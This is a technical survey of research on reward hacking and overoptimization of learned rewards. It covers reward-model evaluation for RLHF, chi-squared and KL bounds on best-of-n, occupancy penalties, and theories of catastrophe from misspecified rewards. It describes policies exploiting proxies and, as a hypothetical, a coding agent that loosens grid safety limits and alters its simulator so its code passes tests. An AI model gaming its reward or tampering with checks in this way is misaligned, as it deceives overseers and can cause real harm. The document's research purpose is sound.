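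A learned reward can fail even when the environment stays the same. Many systems train a reward and a policy together, collecting new preferences as the policy improves, so a good final policy looks like evidence of a good reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference by freezing the reward and using it to train new agents from scratch.

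In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues gave the original agent between 1 million and 8 million training steps while keeping the number of preference comparisons fixed. More steps improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. They suggest that a skilled original agent produces comparisons mostly between good runs, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

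Their second environment had two rooms, and the true reward was given for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom went to the outer room, so the learned reward there was largely arbitrary and sometimes very high. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, the erroneously high rewards shrank and every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging made little difference to the original agents, so one could not tell from their performance whether the reward was safe to reuse.

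Both environments were simple, and longer training of the original agent did not cause significantly more failures in the small environments with discrete states. It is therefore unclear how common the HalfCheetah pattern is.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses human-style preferences to correct flawed rewards. New policies trained on the repaired rewards from different random starting points were nearly optimal in simulators of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than were used during the repair. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as in the repair, which in effect treats the repaired reward as valid only up to the optimization pressure at which they checked it.

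### How well accuracy predicts regret

For language models, the equivalent of retraining is a full RLHF run. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2025) describes this as the gold-standard test but prohibitively expensive. Developers therefore tend to rely on ranking accuracy, which Wen et al. found to be only loosely related to regret.

To see what accuracy *should* predict, they considered the simplest case, in which both the true reward and an independent error are normally distributed. Accuracy then determines how much of an apparent gain in reward is real. Wen and colleagues solved their equations numerically, but the relation has a simple form:

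share of the gain that is real = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy))

with the angle in radians.

| Ranking accuracy | Share of apparent gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If reward models had independent, normally distributed errors, a developer would need to know only their accuracy. But some of the measured results were far from the predicted curve. When one reward model was the gold model, the gold score barely declined under best-of-n. With a different gold model, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal error cannot explain that decline.

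The most informative comparisons also depended on the optimizer. Accuracy predicted regret best for best-of-n when the test pairs compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when they compared very good responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively, so the reward model's ability to rank the best responses matters more. A test set that works well for mild optimization may therefore be too easy for strong optimization.

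Wen and colleagues found that tests did not consistently work better when their responses came from the model that training would optimize. These responses come from the model before optimization, so they may still include few of the kind it will produce afterwards.

Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped somewhat, raising the rank correlation with regret for PPO from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons, and when the number of comparisons was held fixed, the extra responses gave no significant advantage under PPO.

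### Tests that predict optimization better

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for low-compute tests that predict how a reward model behaves under optimization pressure. They used best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems. The problems have known answers, so they used correctness as the true reward. They fitted curves to the learned and true rewards, and measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true-reward curve.

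Measuring overoptimization directly takes over 500,000 scored responses per reward model. Kim and colleagues measured it for 14 reward models, then checked how well 16 smaller tests predicted the results. The table shows how much of the variation in overoptimization four of these tests each explained for one of the two policies.

| Correct solutions in each comparison | Wrong solutions in each comparison | Variation explained |
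|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 94% |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 94% |

The first test was nearly useless, partly because the human solutions were much shorter than the GPT-4 ones, so a reward model could score well just by favouring shorter solutions. The better tests removed such shortcuts and required the reward model to rank every correct solution above every wrong one. Collecting responses from different models also generally helped much more than restyling a single response in several ways.

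These improvements are large, but they apply to best-of-n on mathematics problems, up to a KL of about 5.9 nats. A test that predicts overoptimization in that range may not predict it under stronger optimization. The tests that best predicted overoptimization were also not the best at predicting PPO results. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in overoptimization but 74% of the variation in results after PPO, while another explained over 83% of the variation after PPO.

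Prediction is harder when people want different things. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two older benchmarks in the comparison reached at most 0.09 and 0.14.

Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint from their PPO runs with each reward model. This is reasonable for a developer who can measure quality throughout training and stop at the right time. But it can make two reward models look equally good even if, with one of them, quality would decline steeply soon after the best checkpoint.

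Wolf and colleagues instead compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps throughout training. This comparison requires a gold model, so it is more useful for research than for validating a reward against real people.

A developer can also evaluate the policy directly instead of measuring the reward model's accuracy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates how often a best-of-N response would beat an ordinary response from the base policy. The definition of this win rate does not assume the logistic model of preferences that developers usually use to fit rewards. But each estimate applies to a particular N. With the reward model that has the rare flaw, 99% of the chosen responses would be sound at N = 10, but 37% would be at N = 1,000.

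## How much optimization does a successful validation justify?

Developers would like a rule that turns one validation result into a limit on optimization, so that they don't have to test each value of N separately. Two lines of theory come close. One uses the measured correlation between learned and true reward to derive a lower bound on the true reward of any policy that stays near the base policy. The other uses the number of comparisons used to train a reward model to derive an upper bound on how much any optimizer could gain from it.

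### The correlated-proxy bound

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under the base policy, and hacking as ending up with less true reward than that policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Comparing with the base policy makes sense because a developer could always have kept it. In their traffic simulator, maximizing average speed leads self-driving cars to block a highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway speeds up, but the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations, so the true reward falls far below that of ordinary driving.

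Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true gain:

G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

G and P are the new policy's gains over the base policy in average true reward and average learned reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The last term, χ², is the *chi-squared divergence* between the new policy's occupancy measure, μ, and the base policy's, μ₀. It is the average of μ(s, a)/μ₀(s, a) over what the new policy does, minus one. The bound requires the base policy to have some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

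The proof writes the standardized learned reward under the base policy as r times the standardized true reward, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Optimization can also raise the remainder, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². Subtracting this maximum from P leaves the part of the gain that must come from the true reward, and dividing by r converts it into units of true reward.

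Dividing by r makes a weak correlation look like an advantage. It isn't one, because P can never exceed √χ². The bound is therefore at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², and this fraction rises from 0.27 at r = 0.5 to 0.63 at r = 0.9. (The paper's text says that the bound decreases with r, but its formula for this maximum increases.)

We can test the theorem on the five equally likely responses from the start of this report. Learned reward P had a correlation of 0.94 with the true reward, and fully optimizing it selects response E. That multiplies E's probability by five, so χ² is 4. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 2.2 points, and the actual gain is 2.4. For learned reward Q, which had a lower correlation of 0.76, the guaranteed gain is only 1.6 points, but the actual gain is 5.4.

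### Why chi-squared, and why occupancy measures

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. The difference matters for rare responses. In the earlier example, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand added almost nothing to the KL divergence but produces a chi-squared divergence of about 1.

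P cannot exceed √χ², so a small chi-squared divergence rules out a large gain in learned reward whenever that reward has a finite variance. The rare response's score of 10,000 is enough on its own to give the learned reward a standard deviation of 10 under the base policy. The increase of 10 in the average is therefore one standard deviation, which is the most that √χ² = 1 allows.

A limit on chi-squared divergence also limits KL, which is never more than log(1 + χ²), but a limit on KL does not limit chi-squared. The drawback of a chi-squared limit is that it restricts rare good responses as much as rare bad ones. With χ² capped at 4, a response that the base policy gives once in a million times can become no more common than about once in 500.

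The other choice, comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, matters when actions have lasting effects. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of slipping into a bad state that it can't leave. A new policy raises this chance to 2%. In the good state, the two policies' action probabilities differ by only 0.004 nats of KL divergence. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in the bad state rises from about a half to two-thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no penalty on differences in action probabilities, whatever its form or strength, can guarantee an improvement in true reward in every environment.

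The same thing happens in their glucose simulator, which is a more realistic setting. The proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less of it at each step. Its doses look much like the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same, because nothing happens after the response. They would differ for a model that uses tools or holds a conversation, because its early actions affect its later inputs.

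### How far the guarantee reaches under best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling allows an exact calculation. For a single prompt, it multiplies the density of a response at percentile u of learned reward by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of this ratio under the new policy is n²/(2n − 1), and subtracting one gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

For large n, √χ² is close to √(n/2). If the learned reward is normally distributed, P is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which grows only like √(2 log n). The penalty therefore always exceeds the gain once n is large enough. The table shows where this happens, with gains in standard deviations of true reward.

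| Correlation r | Guarantee is largest at n of | Guaranteed gain there | Gain there if the rewards are jointly normal | Last n with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 57 |
| 0.99 | about 60 | 1.57 | 2.30 | about 1,070 |

A correlation of 0.9 supports about 3 nats of optimization, measured by KL, and a correlation of 0.99 supports about 6. Using 60,000 samples, as Gao and colleagues did, would require a correlation of about 0.9997.

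This still allows more optimization than the earlier bound, under which best-of-n could multiply the average validated error by n. The chi-squared bound starts from the root-mean-square error and multiplies it by about √(n/2). Squaring the errors before averaging gives more weight to large, rare errors, which a plain average hides.

Best-of-n can still raise true reward after the guarantee is lost. If the learned and true rewards are jointly normal, it does so however large n becomes. But the guarantee has to cover every true reward with the same correlation, and one with a correlation of 0.9 can be constructed to make the guarantee at n = 57 exactly zero. This true reward rises with the learned reward up to about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, then falls, and drops below average for the top 1.3% of responses by learned reward.

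| n | True gain, jointly normal rewards | True gain, constructed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| 57 | 2.07 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | −1.27 |

A developer who knows only that the correlation is 0.9 can't tell which column applies. The individual scores behind that correlation give more evidence. Among 500 random responses, about six should come from the top 1.3%, and if all six have poor true scores, the second column starts to look plausible.

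The estimate of r is as open to doubt as the bound. For normal data with a true correlation of 0.9, a test of 500 scored responses would give an estimate between about 0.88 and 0.92, which puts the last guaranteed n between the mid-40s and the low 70s. Rare errors are a bigger problem. If the flaw in the earlier example, which affects one response per 1,000, inflates scores by ten standard deviations, the true correlation is about 0.95. But a test of 500 responses that happens to include no flawed ones would give a correlation of exactly 1, for which the bound has no penalty.

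Pooling prompts when measuring correlation can also overstate how well a reward model will work for best-of-n. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a reward model that recognizes those prompts has a higher correlation, but best-of-n only chooses between answers to the same prompt. If half of the variance in learned reward lies between prompts, P shrinks by a factor of √2 while χ² stays the same. A correlation of 0.9 then supports a guarantee only up to n = 19.

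### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method. It maximizes learned reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², which they estimate by training a network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. In theory, this can't lower true reward below the base policy's, because the bound is zero for the base policy and so its maximum is at least zero. The method isn't guaranteed to improve true reward, though, because for every correlation below 1 they construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

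They tested the method in five environments. Two were the traffic and glucose simulators discussed earlier. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

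| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Best penalty on action probabilities | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
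| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | – |

Without a penalty, the policy earned much less true reward than the base policy in every environment, even though each proxy had correlated positively with the true reward beforehand. Penalizing differences in occupancy raised true reward above the base policy's in every environment. In traffic and glucose monitoring, this penalty achieved around 85% of the gain from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a fifth. Penalties on action probabilities barely helped in the pandemic simulator and didn't help in glucose monitoring.

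Chi-squared divergence did not always give the best result. A KL penalty on occupancy gave the best pandemic result. In RLHF the two divergences were close, at 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, though the chi-squared results varied less between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on the "true" reward because they found that enough optimization could exploit that reward model too.

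The theorem suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the learned reward. The experiments used a range of weights, however, and the table reports results for the one that gave the most true reward. Choosing the weight this way requires access to the true reward, so a developer without that access could do worse than the table shows.

### Training for the worst true reward

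The bound can be tightened. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out exactly how badly a policy could do under any true reward with correlation r. In the same units as before, the worst case is

G = r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

The P² appears because raising the learned reward requires some divergence, and only the remaining divergence could increase the error. For the five responses, this improves the guarantee for P from 2.2 to 2.3 points. For best-of-n with normal scores and a correlation of 0.9, the largest guarantee rises from 0.71 to 0.80 standard deviations and now occurs at n = 8. But both bounds reach zero at the same n, so the sharper formula doesn't extend the range of safe optimization.

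r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, and P/√χ² is the cosine of the angle between the learned reward and the policy's change of behaviour. The guarantee disappears when the two angles add up to more than 90°, as in the early-stopping rule for MDPs. These angles improve on that rule by weighting each state and action by how often the base policy visits it, so ordinary validation data is enough to estimate the angle between the rewards.

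Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize this worst case and compared them with the earlier method in the same five environments. The base policy scores zero in every column of the next table. The worst cases leave out anything the base policy never does, because the true reward for it could be arbitrarily low.

| Environment | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
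|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Compared with ordinary training, worst-case training greatly improved the worst case in most environments but lowered actual true reward in three of them. It still raised actual true reward above the base policy's in all five environments. However, every worst case is negative, so even the policies trained specifically for a guarantee don't have one, and by this measure the base policy is safer than any trained policy.

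Estimating how far a policy had moved from the base policy was part of the problem. In the traffic and tomato environments, policies trained with the original method still visited states and actions that the base policy never did, partly because the network that estimated divergence was undertrained. When that network was trained for longer, the policies stayed closer to the base policy and their worst-case results improved.

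Liu and colleagues tried several values of r, the correlation behind these numbers, and kept the one with the best worst-case result, so r was not measured either. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose monitoring.

Knowing something about the form of the true reward helps more. A version of the method that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's own features had positive worst cases, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. But the true rewards also depend on features that those proxies leave out, commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic. When the worst case was taken over weighted sums of the true reward's features instead, it fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic.

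### How much gain the comparisons can support

Correlation says nothing about how the learned reward came to be accurate. Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward any method could gain from M pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. Whoever collects the comparisons chooses the pairs without knowing the rewards or the future prompt. Then no policy can gain more than

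σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The K part is the square-root law already seen in the curves of Gao and colleagues. The M part comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons include at most 2M responses and give the policy no information about any others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Of the responses included, about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ · √(2 log N).

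A simple procedure comes close to this ceiling. It takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair, and picks the highest-ranked response that is relevant to the prompt. The expected maximum depends on the logarithm of the number of responses, so using √(2M) responses instead of 2M reduces it by a factor of only about √2 when M is large. Random labeling errors change the constants but not the form of the result.

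Doubling the ceiling requires four times as much KL and about the fourth power of the data, for example a trillion relevant comparisons instead of a thousand. KL beyond log(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the ceiling. If one response in a hundred is relevant, 300,000 comparisons therefore support at most 8.7 nats, and ten times as many justify only about 2.3 more. For best-of-n, this suggests letting n grow roughly in proportion to M.

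This theory explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. If the learned reward is the average true reward given the data, as in the main construction, its predictions are right on average even for the responses that an optimizer selects. More optimization then stops raising the true reward but doesn't lower it. True reward falls only if the reward model extrapolates wrongly from its data, as actual reward models do.

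To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. They then found the n with the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the gain at that n. They fitted four formulas, each with a free intercept and slope, to these peak gains for ten dataset sizes.

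| Peak gain depends on | Variation explained, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M but are less decisive between √log M and log M. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M increases by only 40% and is almost linear in log M. For the two larger proxies trained on error-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. For the smallest proxy the difference was not significant, and log M fitted slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong. The distinction affects how much data is needed, because if the gain were proportional to log M, doubling it would only require squaring the number of comparisons.

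Replacing best-of-n with the ideal KL-penalized policy, estimated from the same responses, made almost no difference. The gold scores were also visibly skewed on the prompts the researchers examined, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on the normal distribution the theory assumes.

A developer might not reach these gains in practice, because the researchers used gold reward to find the best n. A developer with less information could easily optimize against the same reward model past the point where gold reward peaks.

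### Finding the turning point

With a correlation of 0.9, the floor guarantees some gain up to about 3 nats, while the ceiling may keep rising to 9 nats or more. A developer has to measure the true reward to find the best stopping point between these. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes measuring it once to calibrate best-of-n and related methods.

Of the four patterns described earlier, only a rise followed by a fall has an interior peak to aim for. The paper calls this peak the *hacking threshold*. If t(u) is the average true reward of responses at percentile u of learned reward, the threshold for best-of-n is the n at which

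∫ t(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

with u running from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n · log u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which for large n means roughly the top 1/n of responses. Increasing n moves probability towards those responses and away from the rest. At the threshold, the true reward gained at the top exactly balances the true reward lost below. For the constructed reward in the earlier table, this happens at about n = 8, although its true gain remains positive until n = 57.

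The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates t(u) from responses scored by both the learned and true rewards, then solves the equation numerically. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks among them with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 this is the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the earlier experiment with a reversal among the top 5% of responses, tuning λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

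True reward can change direction more than once, so the solution may be a dip or a minor peak. It is safer to plot the estimated curve over the whole range of n being considered.

The larger obstacle is that t(u) has to come from true scores. The chi-squared divergence, which also weakens the guarantee as it grows, indicates how many are needed. By the standard formula for reweighted samples, S randomly chosen responses provide about as much information as S/(1 + χ²) responses drawn from the optimized policy. For best-of-n, this is S · (2n − 1)/n². A set of 500 scored responses is therefore equivalent to 95 from the optimized policy at n = 10, about 17 at n = 57 and only one at n = 1,000.

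It is much more efficient to run best-of-n first and have people judge only the responses it selects. Learned scores don't require human judges, so the developer can generate 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts and ask people to judge just the 100 selected responses. This measures true reward at the intended level of optimization, and repeating it at a few smaller values of n would show whether true reward has already started to fall.

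*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* suggests using a language model judge or a larger reward model when human scores are too expensive. If the judge shares the proxy's errors, calibration may place the turning point too late.

Problems with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter language model and used a reward model to select one. To try to prevent the decline without using correct answers, they also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted its prediction error from each score. This error tends to be large on unusual responses, where the reward model is least reliable.

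| Problems | Selected by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward model and penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
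| | Reward model and penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on school mathematics, the only kind of problem used to train it. On the other two sets, choosing responses by typicality alone worked better than combining typicality with the reward model. The reward model therefore made the choices worse there, even with the penalty. Testing only on school mathematics would not have revealed this.

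Accuracy also depends on the weight of the penalty. On school mathematics at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% when the penalty made up a fifth of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up four-fifths. A developer would need some correct answers to choose this weight, even though Yu and colleagues trained the penalty without any.

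## What happens as the optimizer becomes very capable?

The bounds based on correlation and density ratios apply only when the base policy has some chance of doing whatever the optimized policy does. A very capable optimizer can reach outcomes that the base policy never would. Theoretical results for this case depend more on assumptions about the world than on validation data.

### Features that the reward leaves out

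*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that compete for limited resources. A person's utility rises with every feature, but the learned reward includes only some of them. In the paper's example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and its designers reward only the first two. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. It eventually drops below its starting level whichever two features the designers choose.

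A version with two features shows why. Suppose engagement x and well-being y share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, and the true utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each extra unit of a feature adds half as much utility as the one before. The learned reward is x alone, and x starts at 0.

| Engagement x | Well-being y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
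| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

The first five units of engagement are worth more than the well-being lost in gaining them. After that, each further unit adds less value and reduces well-being more, but the optimizer continues because well-being has no effect on its reward.

The final outcome depends on how low well-being can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. If the minimum for well-being were 2, the system would stop at a utility of −0.25, which is still better than at the start. If it were 0, utility would return to its starting level, and as the minimum falls further, the loss grows without limit.

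Their main theorem gives two general conditions for unbounded loss. First, for any utility level, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. True utility then ends up below any chosen level, whatever algorithm does the optimizing. Diminishing returns like those in the example satisfy the first condition. Without them, the result can fail. If true utility were x + y, the system could trade well-being for engagement forever and the total would stay at 10.

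The model also suggests two remedies. One is to hold every omitted feature at its present level, so that any gain in learned reward is a true gain. The other is to keep revising the reward so that it covers the features that currently matter most. In the example, the designers would reach the best possible state by rewarding engagement until x and y both reached 5, then stopping. Revising the reward works only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the system might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in engagement, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

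A learned reward can also fail by including too much. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the true goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then wait a long time before it can return. The learned reward also gives M/20 for each step the agent stays in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. If the agent can't reach the goal more often than about once every 20 steps, it earns more learned reward by staying in the intermediate state forever.

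*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that are wrong about only a few states. In its railway example, the true values are 0.9 if two trains both go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A perfect optimizer will choose the crash if the learned reward is right about the other three states but gives the crash a value of 1. The paper proves that whenever no state has a perfect true value of 1, a test that tolerates even one wrong state will let some catastrophic reward through.

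This doesn't make catastrophe likely. If a random number between 0 and 1 replaced the value of one randomly chosen state, the crash would have the highest learned value only 2.5% of the time. But suppose there are a million states, none with a true value above 0.9, and 1,000 of them have random learned values. One of those 1,000 almost certainly has the highest learned value, so the optimizer effectively ends up in a random state. Whether that is a disaster depends on what random states are like.

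### A reward with too little information

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses this question with a theoretical model. An outcome in the model is a whole trajectory of future events, and the true reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designers fix the learned reward in advance, and it carries at most as many bits of information about the true reward as there are in the message or dataset they provide. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and maximizes expected learned reward.

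They compare the result with two baselines.

- The *contemporary value* is the highest true reward to expect from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or the reward. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the highest true reward to expect from perfectly optimizing a reward that has nothing to do with the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximized an untrained network's score for its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

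Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is much lower than the value of a harmless, ignorant policy, and call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could rule out this failure once they had thought of it, but they could not list every such failure in advance.

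In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. To keep performance at or above the threshold, the learned reward must carry at least

(1/p) · KL(threshold ‖ primordial value)

bits of information. The KL term is the divergence, in bits, between two coin tosses that succeed with those probabilities. The p is the chance that the agent will be able to bring about any particular outcome. The general theorem has the same form, with a slightly higher baseline in place of the primordial value.

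The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable. Identifying one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the reward has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes. The next table uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Bits required, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 1,000 | 9,000 |
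| One in a million | One in a billion | 9 billion |
| One in a trillion | One in a billion | 19 billion |

Each comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons might be enough for the first row but would be too few for the others. The number of bits required only about doubles when safe outcomes become a million times rarer, but it grows a millionfold when outcomes become a million times harder to attain.

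### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into cells that share a reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. If "the grid runs much as it does now" were a single cell that the agent could reach half the time, the 9 billion bits would shrink to 18. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. The theory's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well a reward generalizes, which the theory assumes rather than derives.

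Their illustration is also too pessimistic. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term reflects how many bits it takes to find a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits. The KL term would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extremely rare, which is possible for very long trajectories but needs a separate argument.

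The theory makes two other assumptions, both about the objective. The first is that the objective never changes, which excludes designers who watch the agent and revise its reward, as in the second remedy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The second is that it depends only on outcomes, which excludes rewards for imitating human actions. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that learning preferences during use might avoid the problem. They also leave open whether the theory covers systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed weights, as most developers do, since these systems don't explicitly maximize anything once deployed.

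Finally, the theorem assumes that most attainable outcomes are much worse than the present. This is plausible for an agent that can reshape the physical world, because people depend on many conditions at once and most large, arbitrary changes would disrupt some of them. The assumption matters less for a system that only writes summaries, because a random summary is worse than an ordinary one but does no further harm.

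### When limited capability beats the starting point

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximizes λ times its expected learned reward minus the KL divergence from an even mix of the best uninformed policies. Then for any amount of information, however small, there is a learned reward and a positive λ for which the agent beats the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of those policies have a chance of being truly better than others.

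When λ is close to zero, true reward changes in proportion to the covariance between the policies' learned and true returns. Any learned reward with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' work on correlated proxies. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find λ, and a λ small enough to be safe might produce almost no gain.

### Why gains level off in one model and collapse in another

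In the model of Aouad and colleagues, gains grow with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so too little information makes gains level off instead of causing a catastrophe. The two models are otherwise similar, with independent rewards, limited information and options that may turn out to be unavailable.

The two analyses differ in their starting point. Aouad and colleagues assume that the base policy's average reward equals the average over all options, so choosing an unevaluated option does not lower reward on average. Marklund and colleagues assume that the starting point is far better than a typical option.

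Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the optimizer correctly picks the best of 1,000 evaluated options, which is worth 3.2 on average. This is a gain of 3.2 over a base policy that averages 0, but a loss of 1.8 if the present situation is worth 5. The data, the learned reward and the optimizer are the same in both cases. Heavy-tailed errors or omitted features could increase the loss, but it occurs without them.

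### Systems that model their grader

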